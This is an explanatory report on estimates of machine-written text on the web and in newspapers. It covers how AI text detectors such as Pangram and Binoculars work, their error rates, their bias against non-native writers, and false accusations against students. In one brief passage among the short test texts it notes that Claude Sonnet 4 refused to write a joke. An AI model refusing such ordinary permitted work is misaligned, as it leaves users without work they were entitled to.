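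The share of machine-written articles in newspapers is well below the average for new articles. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% AI-generated and 3.9% mixed. The combined share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. In the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion articles and 0.7% of news articles.

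Some publishers have much higher rates on particular topics than the averages suggest. At Advance Publications, which owns several large regional news sites, Pangram flagged 81% of weather reports. At Boone Newsmedia, a chain of local papers, it flagged 68% of science and technology articles and 56% of lifestyle articles. An editor at the *Post* and an editor at a Boone paper should draw quite different conclusions from the same flag. Readers have little help in telling such cases apart, because only 7 of the 200 flagged articles that Russell and colleagues checked by hand disclosed any use of AI.

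### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Texts | What counted as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages in any language, August 2026 | Generated or edited text | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English web pages, July 2026 | Detector score of at least 0.2 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, dated after ChatGPT's release | Detector score of at least 0.2 | 35% |
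| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages first archived around mid-2025 | Longest paragraph generated or assisted | 35% |
| Graphite | English articles from early 2026 | Most of the text | 50% |
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | Generated or mixed text | 9% |

The two Pew rows come from the same scan, detector and cut-off, so the difference between 10% and 35% must come from the pages. Page age probably explains much of it, but the kind of page may also matter, because pages that carry a date are not a random selection. According to Visokay and colleagues, Dolezal's team sampled one address per website, so a hair salon's site counted as much as a national broadcaster's. This probably raised the team's estimate, since sites that few others link to have the most machine text.

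Whether a study counts AI-edited text as machine-written affects its total more in some genres than in others. Excluding mixed articles would lower Russell and colleagues' figure from 9.1% to 5.2%. The difference is proportionally much larger for opinion pieces. Of 44,803 published between 2022 and 2025, Pangram labelled 0.85% mixed and 0.11% AI-generated. In Graphite's sample, Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9% of articles, so counting or excluding it can't have changed Graphite's total much. The broadest rule counts a page if it includes any AI content. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content*, a 2025 study by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, applied this rule to 900,000 pages. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) cites the study in its work on machine-dominated websites.

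Pew and Visokay's team disagree even though both ran the same openly released Pangram model on the same archive within a month of each other. This is partly because they gave it different text. Pew used the whole body text of every English page, including pages with very little on them. Visokay's team stripped out menus and footers and dropped short pages, which removed many pages where machine text is rare. They calculate that if they had kept all English pages and skipped the stripping, their detector would have flagged roughly 13% to 19%. That entire range is above Pew's 10%, although they describe it as bracketing Pew's figure.

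The cut-off probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. The model gives each page a score from 0 to 1, and Pew counted pages at 0.2 or higher because this brought its totals close to those of Pangram's commercial version 3.3. At that setting, the model flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. At the setting Visokay's team used, it flagged 4.5% of old English-only pages, so that setting seems more lenient. A more lenient setting flags more pages of both kinds, human-written and machine-written.

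Finally, Pew reported the share of pages flagged, while Visokay's team reported a corrected estimate. The correction can't explain the whole gap. If a third of English pages were machine-written, Pew's detector would have to miss more than 70% of the machine-written ones to flag only 10% of pages.

Two detectors can also produce matching totals while disagreeing about individual pages. Pew ran 62,370 pages through both the open model and version 3.3, and the two agreed on 96% of them, but most of the pages were human-written and easy to agree on. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.61. If both models flagged about the same number of pages, these figures imply that fewer than half of the pages flagged by at least one model were flagged by both. This matters less for a survey, where mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the total, than for the owner of a wrongly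 flagged page.

### Correcting a count of flags

There is something circular about all these estimates. A reader needs the base rate to know what a flag is worth, and the researchers get the base rate by counting flags. The way out is that a count doesn't require anyone to know which flags are wrong, only how many are likely to be. The flagged share has two parts, the machine texts the detector catches and the human texts it flags by mistake:

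flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives what epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Take 10,000 pages of which a detector flags 1,000, as in Pew's last sample, and suppose that its false-positive rate is 1% and its sensitivity 72%. If every page were human-written, there would still be 100 flags, so 900 need another explanation. Replacing a human page with a machine page raises the expected number of flags by 0.72 − 0.01 = 0.71. It therefore takes 900 / 0.71, or about 1,270 machine pages, to produce the extra flags, and the true share is 12.7%. The correction raises the estimate here because the detector misses more machine pages than it wrongly flags human ones. (The 72% is Visokay and colleagues' figure for their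 own cut-off. Pew's stricter one probably catches less, which would raise the estimate further.)

The same formula barely changes Graphite's result, lowering it from 49.9% to about 49.6%. The three detectors flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, and on average missed about 1% of 6,000 articles that Graphite generated. The false-positive rates look solid because they come from the same kind of article as the main sample. The miss rate is less convincing because Graphite tested only articles that came straight from a model working from a short summary, not drafts that a person had then rewritten. If the detectors caught only 72% of the machine-written articles that people actually publish, the true share would be 69%.

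### Old pages as a control

To use the formula, researchers need error rates for the pages they are studying. Visokay and colleagues got their false-positive rates from the 30 scans made before January 2022, in which they treated nearly every flag as a mistake. A few of those pages may contain text from early models such as GPT-2. Counting them as human overstates the false-positive rate and understates the current share of machine-written text. This bias is probably tiny. In a random sample of 20,100 of the old pages, the open model flagged 1,593, and Pangram's commercial version 4 flagged none of those.

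On the old pages, the open model's false-positive rate was 4.5% for English-only pages and 28.5% for bilingual ones, far above the team's 1% target. A foreign-language menu or footer can be enough to make a page count as bilingual, because Common Crawl's label covers the whole page. Even among English-only pages, the rate ranged from 2.2% on .edu sites to 5.2% on .com sites, and reached 7.9% on the most-linked sites.

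Bilingual pages have a lower base rate as well as more false positives, so a flag on them is even less likely to be correct than in the previous section, which used the same base rate for both kinds of page. The next table applies the August 2026 shares to 10,000 pages of each kind. For illustration, it assumes 72% sensitivity for both, the model's sensitivity on RAID, a public collection of texts from many language models.

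| | English-only pages | Bilingual pages |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written or machine-edited | 3,280 | 2,020 |
| Of these, flagged | 2,362 | 1,454 |
| Human-written | 6,720 | 7,980 |
| Of these, flagged | 302 | 2,274 |
| Flags that are right | 89% | 39% |

With the same model and threshold, nine in ten flags are correct on English-only pages, but only four in ten are correct on bilingual pages. Someone who estimated the share of machine-written pages by counting flags would get 37% for bilingual pages, almost double the true share in the example, and 27% for English-only pages. They would wrongly conclude that the bilingual pages had more machine text.

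The correction fixes the total, but when false positives are common, a small error in their assumed rate can change the estimate a lot. If the rate on bilingual pages were 25% instead of 28.5%, the same number of flags would imply a true share of 26%, and if it were 32%, they would imply 13%. On English-only pages, an error of the same size would move the estimate only between 29% and 36%.

Sensitivity is harder to estimate because nobody has a labelled sample of machine-written web pages. Visokay's team used test collections instead, leaving out one that overlapped with the open model's training data. Including it would have raised the model's apparent sensitivity from about 73% to 90% and lowered the estimated share of machine text by roughly a fifth. For languages other than English, the machine-written test texts all came from models of around 2023, and the open model caught only 36%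 of them. Because the estimate is divided by sensitivity, such a low figure magnifies every other error, making the 17% for pages without English the least certain figure in the study. Under other reasonable assumptions, it ranged from 13% to 18%.

The overall estimate also depends on the single shift in error rates that the team allowed after 2021. With that shift, the figure for August 2026 stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% in every version that also let the share of machine text change over time. Holding the share constant gave 5.2%, and allowing no shift in error rates gave 27.7%, but both versions fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot that let the false-positive rate drift continuously, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift the team allowed. The model fitted the pilot data about equally well with or without this drift. The published 95% interval of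 22.9% to 24.4% leaves out this uncertainty, so "about a quarter" is safer to quote than "23.6%".

### When detectors make the same mistakes

Visokay and colleagues ran a second detector, Binoculars, on every page containing English. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, whereas Pangram trained its model on labelled examples. The researchers' statistical model assumes that, among pages of the same origin (human or machine), a mistake by one detector doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely.

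The two detectors' errors on human text were almost exactly independent. Both flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million old pages, close to the 5,422 expected from independent errors. If one detector wrongly flags a person's writing, the other is therefore no more likely to flag it than anyone else's, so a flag from both is much stronger evidence of machine writing than a flag from one.

The assumption that the detectors' errors are independent failed on machine text. The open Pangram model missed 28% of the RAID texts and Binoculars missed 27%, so if their errors were independent, both would have missed fewer than 8%. The counts imply that both missed about 13%. Machine text that one detector misses is therefore more likely to be missed by the other, and two clean results are weaker evidence of human writing than multiplying their likelihood ratios would suggest. This biases the survey slightly toward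 underestimating machine text, because its model overstates the probability that a page is human when neither detector flags it.

Two detectors from the same company share even more of their errors. Pangram 4 missed 4% of the RAID texts that the open model caught, but 36% of those the open model missed. Both failed on about 10% of the texts, nearly three times as many as if their errors were independent. The team therefore left Pangram 4 out of the estimate and used it only as a check. A teacher who gets a clean result from one of these detectors and runs the other for a second opinion learns much less than the second detector's accuracy figure implies.

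In the most recent scans, Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the English pages that the open Pangram model flagged, though it had caught between 34% and 73% of machine texts in the test collections. Either Binoculars misses most machine text on the web, or many of Pangram's flags are wrong. The team's analysis favors the first explanation, which is plausible because Binoculars did worst on text that people had written together with a model. Either way, the estimate of a quarter depends almost entirely on Pangram.

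Pew, Dolezal's team and Russell's team also used Pangram software, and two of Russell's co-authors, Emi and Spero, built the detector. A blind spot in Pangram's approach could therefore affect most of the figures in this section. Graphite provides the best independent check because it also used detectors from GPTZero and Copyleaks, which showed a similar rise and plateau. But Graphite tested only new English articles, and no comparable check exists for the web as a whole.

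## How AI text detectors work and how often they err

Visokay's team ran two detectors on web pages. Binoculars is a zero-shot detector, meaning that it needs no training on examples of machine writing, while Pangram is a classifier trained on labelled texts.

### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model works through a text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity summarizes how unlikely the actual tokens were. For a text of *L* tokens,

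log perplexity = −(1 / *L*) × [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + … + log P(token *L* | all earlier tokens)]

Suppose a model assigns the words of a four-word sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The perplexity is the fourth root of 2 × 4 × 2 × 4, or about 2.8, which is roughly equivalent to choosing among three equally likely words each time. If the writer replaces the last word with one that has a probability of 1/1,024, the perplexity rises to about 11.3.

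Language models are trained to minimize log perplexity, as Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. A model's own output therefore tends to have low perplexity, while people choose less expected words. The simplest zero-shot detector flags every text with perplexity below some threshold.

That detector fails on famous texts. The Declaration of Independence appears so often in training data that it is highly predictable to models, so the detector flags it as machine-written. The detector also fails when its user doesn't know the prompt, which Hans and colleagues call the "capybara problem". If someone asks a chatbot about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer will contain both "capybara" and "astrophysicist". Without the prompt, that pairing is very surprising, so the detector classifies the answer as human-written.

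DetectGPT, a method from 2023, compares a text with close variants of itself. A second model makes many small changes to the text, and the detector checks how they affect its probability. Machine text usually sits near a local peak, where almost any change makes it less probable, whereas a change to human text may raise or lower the probability. Fast-DetectGPT, which *SPADE* (2026), a paper on a newer detector, uses for comparison, skips the rewriting. At each position it draws alternative tokens from a model's own predictions, and it then computes

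score = (log P(text) − average log P(alternatives)) / standard deviation of log P(alternatives)

*On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of score for 5,400 pairs of texts. The score averaged 1.43 for machine text and about 0 for human text.

Binoculars instead estimates how surprising a machine's choice of words would be in the same context. It uses two closely related models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct. If *p* and *q* are their probabilities for the next token, then

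log cross-perplexity = −(1 / *L*) × the sum of *p*(*v*) × log *q*(*v*) over every position and every token *v* in the vocabulary

Binoculars score = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity

The numerator of the Binoculars score depends on the words the writer chose, while the denominator depends on what the two models predict at each point, so an odd context raises both. A paragraph GPT-4 wrote about the capybara had a log perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text, so a detector using perplexity alone would have classified it as human. Its Binoculars score was 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly flagged it as machine-written.

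Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars detected over 90% of machine texts from ChatGPT and other models with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It has done much worse on web text and on the test collections of Visokay's team. One reason is that its score measures whether a model similar to Falcon could have produced the text. The US Constitution scores 0.76, well inside the machine range, and two of the ten other famous texts the researchers tried also fall in that range. Human writing averages about 1 and strings of random tokens about 1.35, so Binoculars confidently classifies gibberish as human.

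Common phrases can cause false positives. Guo and colleagues give the example of a human-written sentence that begins "We propose an efficient framework". Researchers and chatbots both use this phrase often, so a score averaged over the whole sentence can make it look machine-written. Most of the useful evidence lies in the less predictable words. In one comparison on news text, machine-chosen words were 9.7 times as probable as human-chosen words at the least predictable positions, but only 1.4 times as probable at the most predictable ones. The team's detector therefore scores only the least predictable part of each text.

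### Training a classifier on paired texts

A classifier trained to separate human texts from chatbot texts may learn differences in topic or length if the two sets also differ in those ways. To avoid this, Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, paired each human text with a machine-written "synthetic mirror". For a review, they asked a model to review the same business with the same star rating and length. For an essay, they had a model suggest a title for it and then write a new essay under that title. They also removed openings such as "Sure, here is an essay", because a classifier could otherwise identify machine-written texts by those alone.

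Accuracy levelled off at around 400,000 training texts and stayed below 98% even with a million, because most of the pairs were too easy to improve the classifier further. Emi and Spero therefore looked for harder cases. They ran the partly trained classifier over millions of human texts from 2021 or earlier, collected some of those it wrongly flagged, and made a mirror for each. They added these texts and their mirrors to the training set, trained again, and repeated the process until the classifier stopped improving. The false-positive rate on about 4 million human texts they had set aside fell from 2.29% to 0.02%.

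This 0.02% is weak evidence about student essays because it is an average weighted by genre, and reviews and books made up roughly four-fifths of the original 28 million texts. Student writing accounted for 23,000 of them, too few for the search for hard cases.

A classifier with only two labels, human and AI-generated, has no suitable label for AI-edited text. EditLens, Pangram's model for measuring AI editing, scores text on a scale instead. Its developers trained it on human texts edited by language models, labeling each with its measured distance from the original. In the version that Shan and colleagues tested, a score below 0.16 means human, above 0.63 means AI-generated, and anything in between means edited. Editing leaves traces that such a model can use. "Notably" is 27 times as common in the edited texts as in human ones, and "consequently" about 21 times.

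A light polish of the whole text and a heavy rewrite of one paragraph can produce the same score. *MixDetect* (2026), a paper on locating AI edits word by word, measures separately how much of a text the AI changed and how heavily it changed it. Its combined score followed the requested amount of polishing better than EditLens did, but the rank correlation was only 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that gap may arise because models polished more or less than the user asked. The correlation with the number of words that Grammarly actually changed was 0.72. These scores can separate light from heavy editing on average, but they are too rough to decide a case close to a cut-off.

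### An independent comparison

Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and an open one on 1,992 passages written by people before 2020. The passages were 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and at about the same length. The open detector was a RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI had trained on the output of GPT-2, a much older model.

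Each detector gives a score from 0 to 1, or one that can be converted to that scale. The next table shows the error rates when text scoring 0.5 or higher counts as AI, then the miss rates when the researchers adjusted each threshold to cap false positives. The ranges cover the four models.

| Detector | Human passages flagged at 0.5 | Machine passages missed at 0.5 | Missed under a 0.5% cap | Missed under a 1% cap |
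|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.25–2.9% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The cap makes the comparison fairer because a score of 0.5 means something different for each detector. RoBERTa flags nearly everything at 0.5, which is the only reason it seems to miss the fewest machine passages. Pangram flagged no human writing at 0.5, so its threshold could be lowered to catch more machine text while staying within the cap.

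GPTZero's 100% miss rate comes from the way it scores text. It gave almost every passage a score very close to 0 or 1, and 14 of the human passages were among those at the top. Any threshold high enough to avoid flagging those 14 would also miss the machine passages. An institution that caps false positives at 0.5% therefore couldn't use GPTZero's score at all, while one with a cap of 1% would find it quite good.

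Originality.ai's results depended heavily on which model had written the text. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 2.7% of Gemini's passages and 37% of Claude Opus 4's. An institution that doesn't know which chatbot its writers use can't tell which rate applies.

All three commercial detectors did worse on short texts. Jabarian and Imas calculated the false-positive rates in the next table using a separate threshold for each genre, chosen to maximize the gap between sensitivity and the false-positive rate.

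| Genre | Average words | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0% | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0.13% |
| News | 460 | 0.08% | 1.0% | 0.26% |
| Blog posts | 199 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.75% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% |

These figures make the detectors look somewhat more accurate than they are, because the researchers used the same passages to choose the thresholds and to measure the errors. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.000 for novels, and a user with a new kind of text would have no way of knowing where to set it.

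In reviews under 50 words, Pangram flagged 1.9% of human-written Amazon reviews and 2.5% of human-written restaurant reviews, while GPTZero flagged 3.0% and 3.3%. The researchers left out Originality.ai because it rejected some passages as too short. On very short news passages by Claude Opus 4, Pangram missed 22% and GPTZero 44%. All the miss rates for short news are multiples of one ninth, so there were probably only nine such passages, of which Pangram missed two and GPTZero four. The short machine texts also vary in quality, and one example in the paper is Claude Sonnet 4's refusal to write a joke.

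Jabarian and Imas conclude that, of the four detectors they tested, only Pangram can meet a strict cap on false positives and still catch most machine text. Their results support this for passages written entirely by machine, but their main comparison includes no AI-edited text. Half of the human passages are long novel excerpts, which are probably the easiest to classify, so someone checking reviews would see higher error rates than the overall figures.

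### Essays from before ChatGPT

An institution can also test a detector on its own archive. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* did this with applications to an American master's program in public policy, each containing five essays of 250 to 500 words. The researchers treated every flag on an essay from 2020 to 2022 as an error, and the next table gives the range over those three years.

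| What counts as AI use | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed" with high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed" with any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Under the strictest definitions, the rates are roughly as low as those Jabarian and Imas found for long texts, which is encouraging because these essays come from real applications. But the program banned all AI writing, so an administrator might reasonably want to count "mixed" verdicts too. With Pangram, that would have flagged nearly one in eight applicants from 2022.

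The detector wrongly flagged 2.8% of essays but 11.9% of applicants, mostly because each applicant submitted five essays. If an error were equally likely on every essay, about 13% of applicants would have been flagged at least once. The actual share was close to that, which suggests that the flags were spread over many applicants. It would have been much lower if a few people's natural style had caused most of the flags.

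Pangram's higher rate in 2022 may partly reflect real AI use. The researchers assume that no applicant used a language model, but the deadline that year came one day after ChatGPT's release, and a few applicants may have used it or an earlier writing tool. Pangram's "mixed" label would have been a problem even in 2020 and 2021, when it raised the share of applicants flagged from well under 1% to between 6% and 7%.

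### Why error rates fail to transfer

A detector can do very well on one collection of texts by learning how that collection was put together. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with small classifiers that used 30 measurable features, such as sentence length, vocabulary and grammatical errors. They trained the classifiers on PAN CLEF, a public collection of essays, news and fiction, and on COLING, a broader one that includes peer reviews, student essays and scientific papers.

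In one study, the best classifier trained on the PAN CLEF collection reached an F1 of 97 out of 100 on new texts from that collection and placed second in a public competition. On the COLING collection, its score fell to 77. Another classifier fell from 97 to 67. Classifiers trained on COLING scored between 78 and 83 on PAN CLEF, about as well as on COLING itself, so training on a more varied collection may help, though COLING is also harder.

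Even the scores that held up are less impressive than they look. The team checked its best COLING classifier on 10,000 texts, 6,280 of them machine-written. The classifier caught 6,141 of those, but it also flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts, a false-positive rate of 74%. Its F1 score was still 81. A program that flagged every text would have scored 77, because F1 doesn't count the human texts a detector correctly clears.

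The classifier relied most on the number of paragraphs. Half of the human texts it correctly cleared had at least 17 paragraphs, while the typical machine text had one, so it tended to flag human texts with a single paragraph. The difference in paragraph counts came from how someone formatted the collection. Pasting an essay into a detector and losing the line breaks could cause the same error.

Commercial detectors are much larger and are trained on far more text, so Pudasaini and colleagues' error rates don't apply to them. But layout affects them too, as with the page templates that seem to have caused errors in the open Pangram model. In the admissions study, the researchers stripped essay questions, student details and formatting marks from the files before running the detectors. The clean-up changed the verdict on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. Nobody knows which verdicts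 were right, but removing this material should not change a detector's verdict on the essay itself.

Detectors can also err more on genres missing from their training data. Emi and Spero first trained Pangram without any email and tested it on Enron's email archive, where it wrongly flagged 0.8% of messages as AI-written. After they added most of the archive to the training data, it made no errors on 1,000 messages they had held back. A company using the detector on another kind of document it wasn't trained on should expect an error rate closer to 0.8%.

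New language models mostly affect the miss rate. Pudasaini's team collected text from three models released after both of its training collections. The best PAN CLEF classifier missed 23% of GPT-5.2's texts and 0.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's, while the best COLING classifier missed 3% of GPT-5.2's and 18% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Neither is better in general, and an institution could not have predicted which one would fail on which model.

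The RoBERTa detector in Jabarian and Imas's comparison is an extreme example of a classifier that hasn't kept up with newer models. Given one news article by Claude Sonnet 4 and one by a person, it rated Claude's as more likely to be machine-written only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance.

Training on a wide range of text can delay this decline. In 2024, Emi and Spero tested Pangram on seven open models that it had not been trained on, and it detected at least 99.6% of each model's texts at a 1% false positive rate. Combining classifiers also helps. Pudasaini's team combined its four PAN CLEF classifiers and tested them on a third collection, where the average F1 was 95, compared with 64 for the best single classifier. These results are good reasons not to dismiss detectors altogether, though both tests used unaltered model output.

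Text length and language limit the accuracy of any detector. Pudasaini and colleagues found that false positives were especially common among texts of around 34 words, where features such as sentence variety mean very little. Binoculars rarely flags human text in languages such as Bulgarian and Urdu, but it misses much of the machine text, probably because the Falcon models write those languages badly. Hans and colleagues expect that a stronger multilingual pair of models would do better. More examples can improve a trained classifier. After adding other languages to the training data, Emi and Spero reported accuracy of at least 98% on Spanish, French, Chinese and several more. Those tests used reviews, encyclopedia articles and news, so the error rate on other kinds of writing, such as French student essays, is unknown.

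### What zero errors can prove

A company may test its detector on human texts, find no errors and advertise a false-positive rate of zero. How much this means depends on the number of texts. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent texts is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a detector wrongly flags 0.6% of human texts, the chance that a test on 500 of them finds no errors is 0.994^500, or about 5%. Setting this chance to 5% for a test on *n* human texts and solving for the true error rate *p* gives the usual upper limit when no errors are found, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* for large samples.

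| Human texts with no errors | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 91 English-test essays (Emi and Spero) | 3.2% |
| 100 restaurant reviews (Jabarian and Imas, Pangram at 0.5) | 3.0% |
| 500 texts | 0.6% |
| 1,000 Enron emails (Emi and Spero) | 0.3% |
| 1,992 passages (Jabarian and Imas, Pangram at 0.5) | 0.15% |
| 3,907 school essays (Emi and Spero) | 0.08% |

The difference between a false-positive rate of zero and one of 0.6% matters most when machine text is rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 essays are machine-written and the detector catches 90 of those 100. If its false-positive rate is zero, every flag is right. If the rate is 0.6%, the detector also flags about 59 human-written essays, and only about 60% of its flags are right. A test on 500 texts is too small to distinguish these two rates.

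Small samples also limit what a cap can guarantee. Jabarian and Imas's cap of 0.5% allowed about ten wrong flags among 1,992 passages. With so few errors, the true rate on new passages of the same kind could plausibly be from about 0.24% to 0.92%. Their strictest cap was 0.01%, but a single error in 1,992 is 0.05%, so the collection was too small to test it. Confirming a rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000 human texts without an error.

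Pangram has also been tested on larger samples. Version 4 flagged two of 20,100 old web pages, which puts its false-positive rate on such pages below about 0.03%, with the same 95% confidence. This is strong evidence about web pages, but the calculation assumes that the tested texts are a random sample of the kind the detector will check later. Testing another 10,000 novel excerpts, for example, would not lower the limit for restaurant reviews.

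## Who is wrongly flagged and what follows

A detector's false-positive rate is an average, and some people's honest writing is flagged much more often. Detectors that measure predictability are more likely to wrongly flag people who write predictably. Schnell points out that someone writing in a second language may keep to a narrower vocabulary and familiar grammar, and that technical fields encourage standard formulations. A careful writer of any background may also remove the oddities that a language model would not have predicted. Templates probably have a similar effect, because lab reports and cover letters follow a set order and reuse stock sentences, which makes much of their text easy to predict.

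Like the Declaration of Independence, published books can be wrongly flagged because they may be in the models' training data. In late 2022, the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from her 2019 book, and one detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written one of them. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) gives this example and quotes the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch on habits that can make any text more likely to be flagged, including frequent em dashes, ideas grouped in threes and sentences that open with "notably" or "crucially". Detectors weigh patterns across the whole text, so one em dash won't decide the result, but many people wrote this way long before ChatGPT.

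### Second-language writers

The best-known evidence that detectors treat some writers unfairly is from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL English test. According to Schnell, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91, and all seven flagged 18.

The detectors' errors were concentrated on particular essays. If the seven detectors had erred independently, all seven would have flagged about three essays at most (0.613^7 × 91), but they flagged 18. Those 18 essays also had significantly lower perplexity. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the essays, the average false-positive rate fell to 11.6%. An honest student with limited English could therefore have lowered the risk of being flagged by using AI.

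Jiang and colleagues (2024) used perplexity and other linguistic features to build detectors for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a test for applicants to graduate school. According to Schnell, these detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly, and the team found no evidence that they were biased against non-native writers. So a detector can use perplexity without penalizing second-language prose, at least when its makers develop it on the kind of essay it will check, but few universities have a detector built for their own students' coursework.

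In August 2026, Park, Jeong and Kim published a much larger study, *Style as a Confound*. They ran 13 openly available detectors on 135,389 documents that non-native authors had sent to Wordvice, an English-editing company where one of the three researchers works, and on the version of each that a native-speaking editor had returned. They counted every flag as an error for the 104,752 pairs of original and edited documents from 2018 to 2022. The next table gives the results for six of the detectors. Log-rank scores how high each word ranks among a model's predictions, while MAGE and RADAR, like RoBERTa, are trained classifiers.

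| Detector | Original documents flagged | Edited documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Park and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for all 13 detectors. That threshold suits some of them badly, as it did RoBERTa in Jabarian and Imas's comparison, which makes the highest figures less alarming. The lowest figures are not very reassuring, because the study included no machine-written texts, and a detector that never flagged anything would have had a perfect record. The study also had no comparison group of native speakers, so it can't show whether non-native authors are wrongly flagged more often than others.

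The study is much better evidence about editing, because the author and content stay the same within each pair. After a human editor polished the English, Fast-DetectGPT flagged more of the documents and MAGE flagged fewer than half as many as before. The more the editor changed, the further MAGE's scores fell. Wordvice lets its editors use AI only to check for mechanical errors, so these shifts came mostly from human work. A researcher who pays for such editing can't know whether it will raise or lower the risk of a flag, because that depends on which detector the journal uses.

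Park and colleagues tested no commercial products. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives on non-native English. Emi and Spero, for example, found none in a small test on essays from English exams. Liang's team found severe bias, but their result should not be quoted as the error rate of a good commercial detector in 2026.

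### Forty essays

Even a low error rate adds up for someone who writes a lot. Suppose a student hands in 40 pieces of work over a degree, all written without AI, and each has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged. If the errors are independent, the student has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.99^40) of being flagged at least once.

This assumes that every student has the same 1% risk. If errors cluster on particular writers, fewer students get a flag, but some of them get many. The next table shows 10,000 honest students who each submit 40 essays. In every row the average false-positive rate is 1%, so the university can expect 4,000 wrong flags.

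| How the risk is spread | Students with at least one flag | Students with three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 3,310 | 75 |
| 10.5% for 500 students, 0.5% for the rest | 2,220 | 413 |
| 20% for 500 students, none for the rest | 500 | 496 |

A university that tracks only its average error rate can't tell these situations apart. The difference matters most when a student comes before a panel for the third time. If errors are independent, fewer than 1% of honest students will ever be flagged three times, so three flags are much stronger evidence than one. In the middle row, about four in five of the 500 high-risk students will be flagged three times. Their third flag adds little evidence to the first, because the same writing habits probably caused both.

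Pangram wrongly flagged almost as many applicants in the admissions essays as it would have if its errors were independent, which suggests that current commercial detectors are closer to the top row. A small group of writers could still have a much higher risk than everyone else.

Penalties often rise with each offense, so someone wrongly flagged once risks a harsher penalty if flagged again. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that Newby's parents hired a lawyer when they learned that another alleged offense could mean expulsion.

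### The Adelphi ruling

In November 2024, Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay he had worked on with a tutor from a university support program. His professor gave it a zero and reported him for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. According to Newsday, the university considered the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student, while Newby attributed its style to his disabilities and the tutoring.

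The professor reported that Newby had admitted using Grammarly, but Newby stated in his court petition that he had denied using it to write the essay. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. The university's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then wrote to Newby, apparently surprised that the office had not reached its own decision, and encouraged him to contest the finding. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal.

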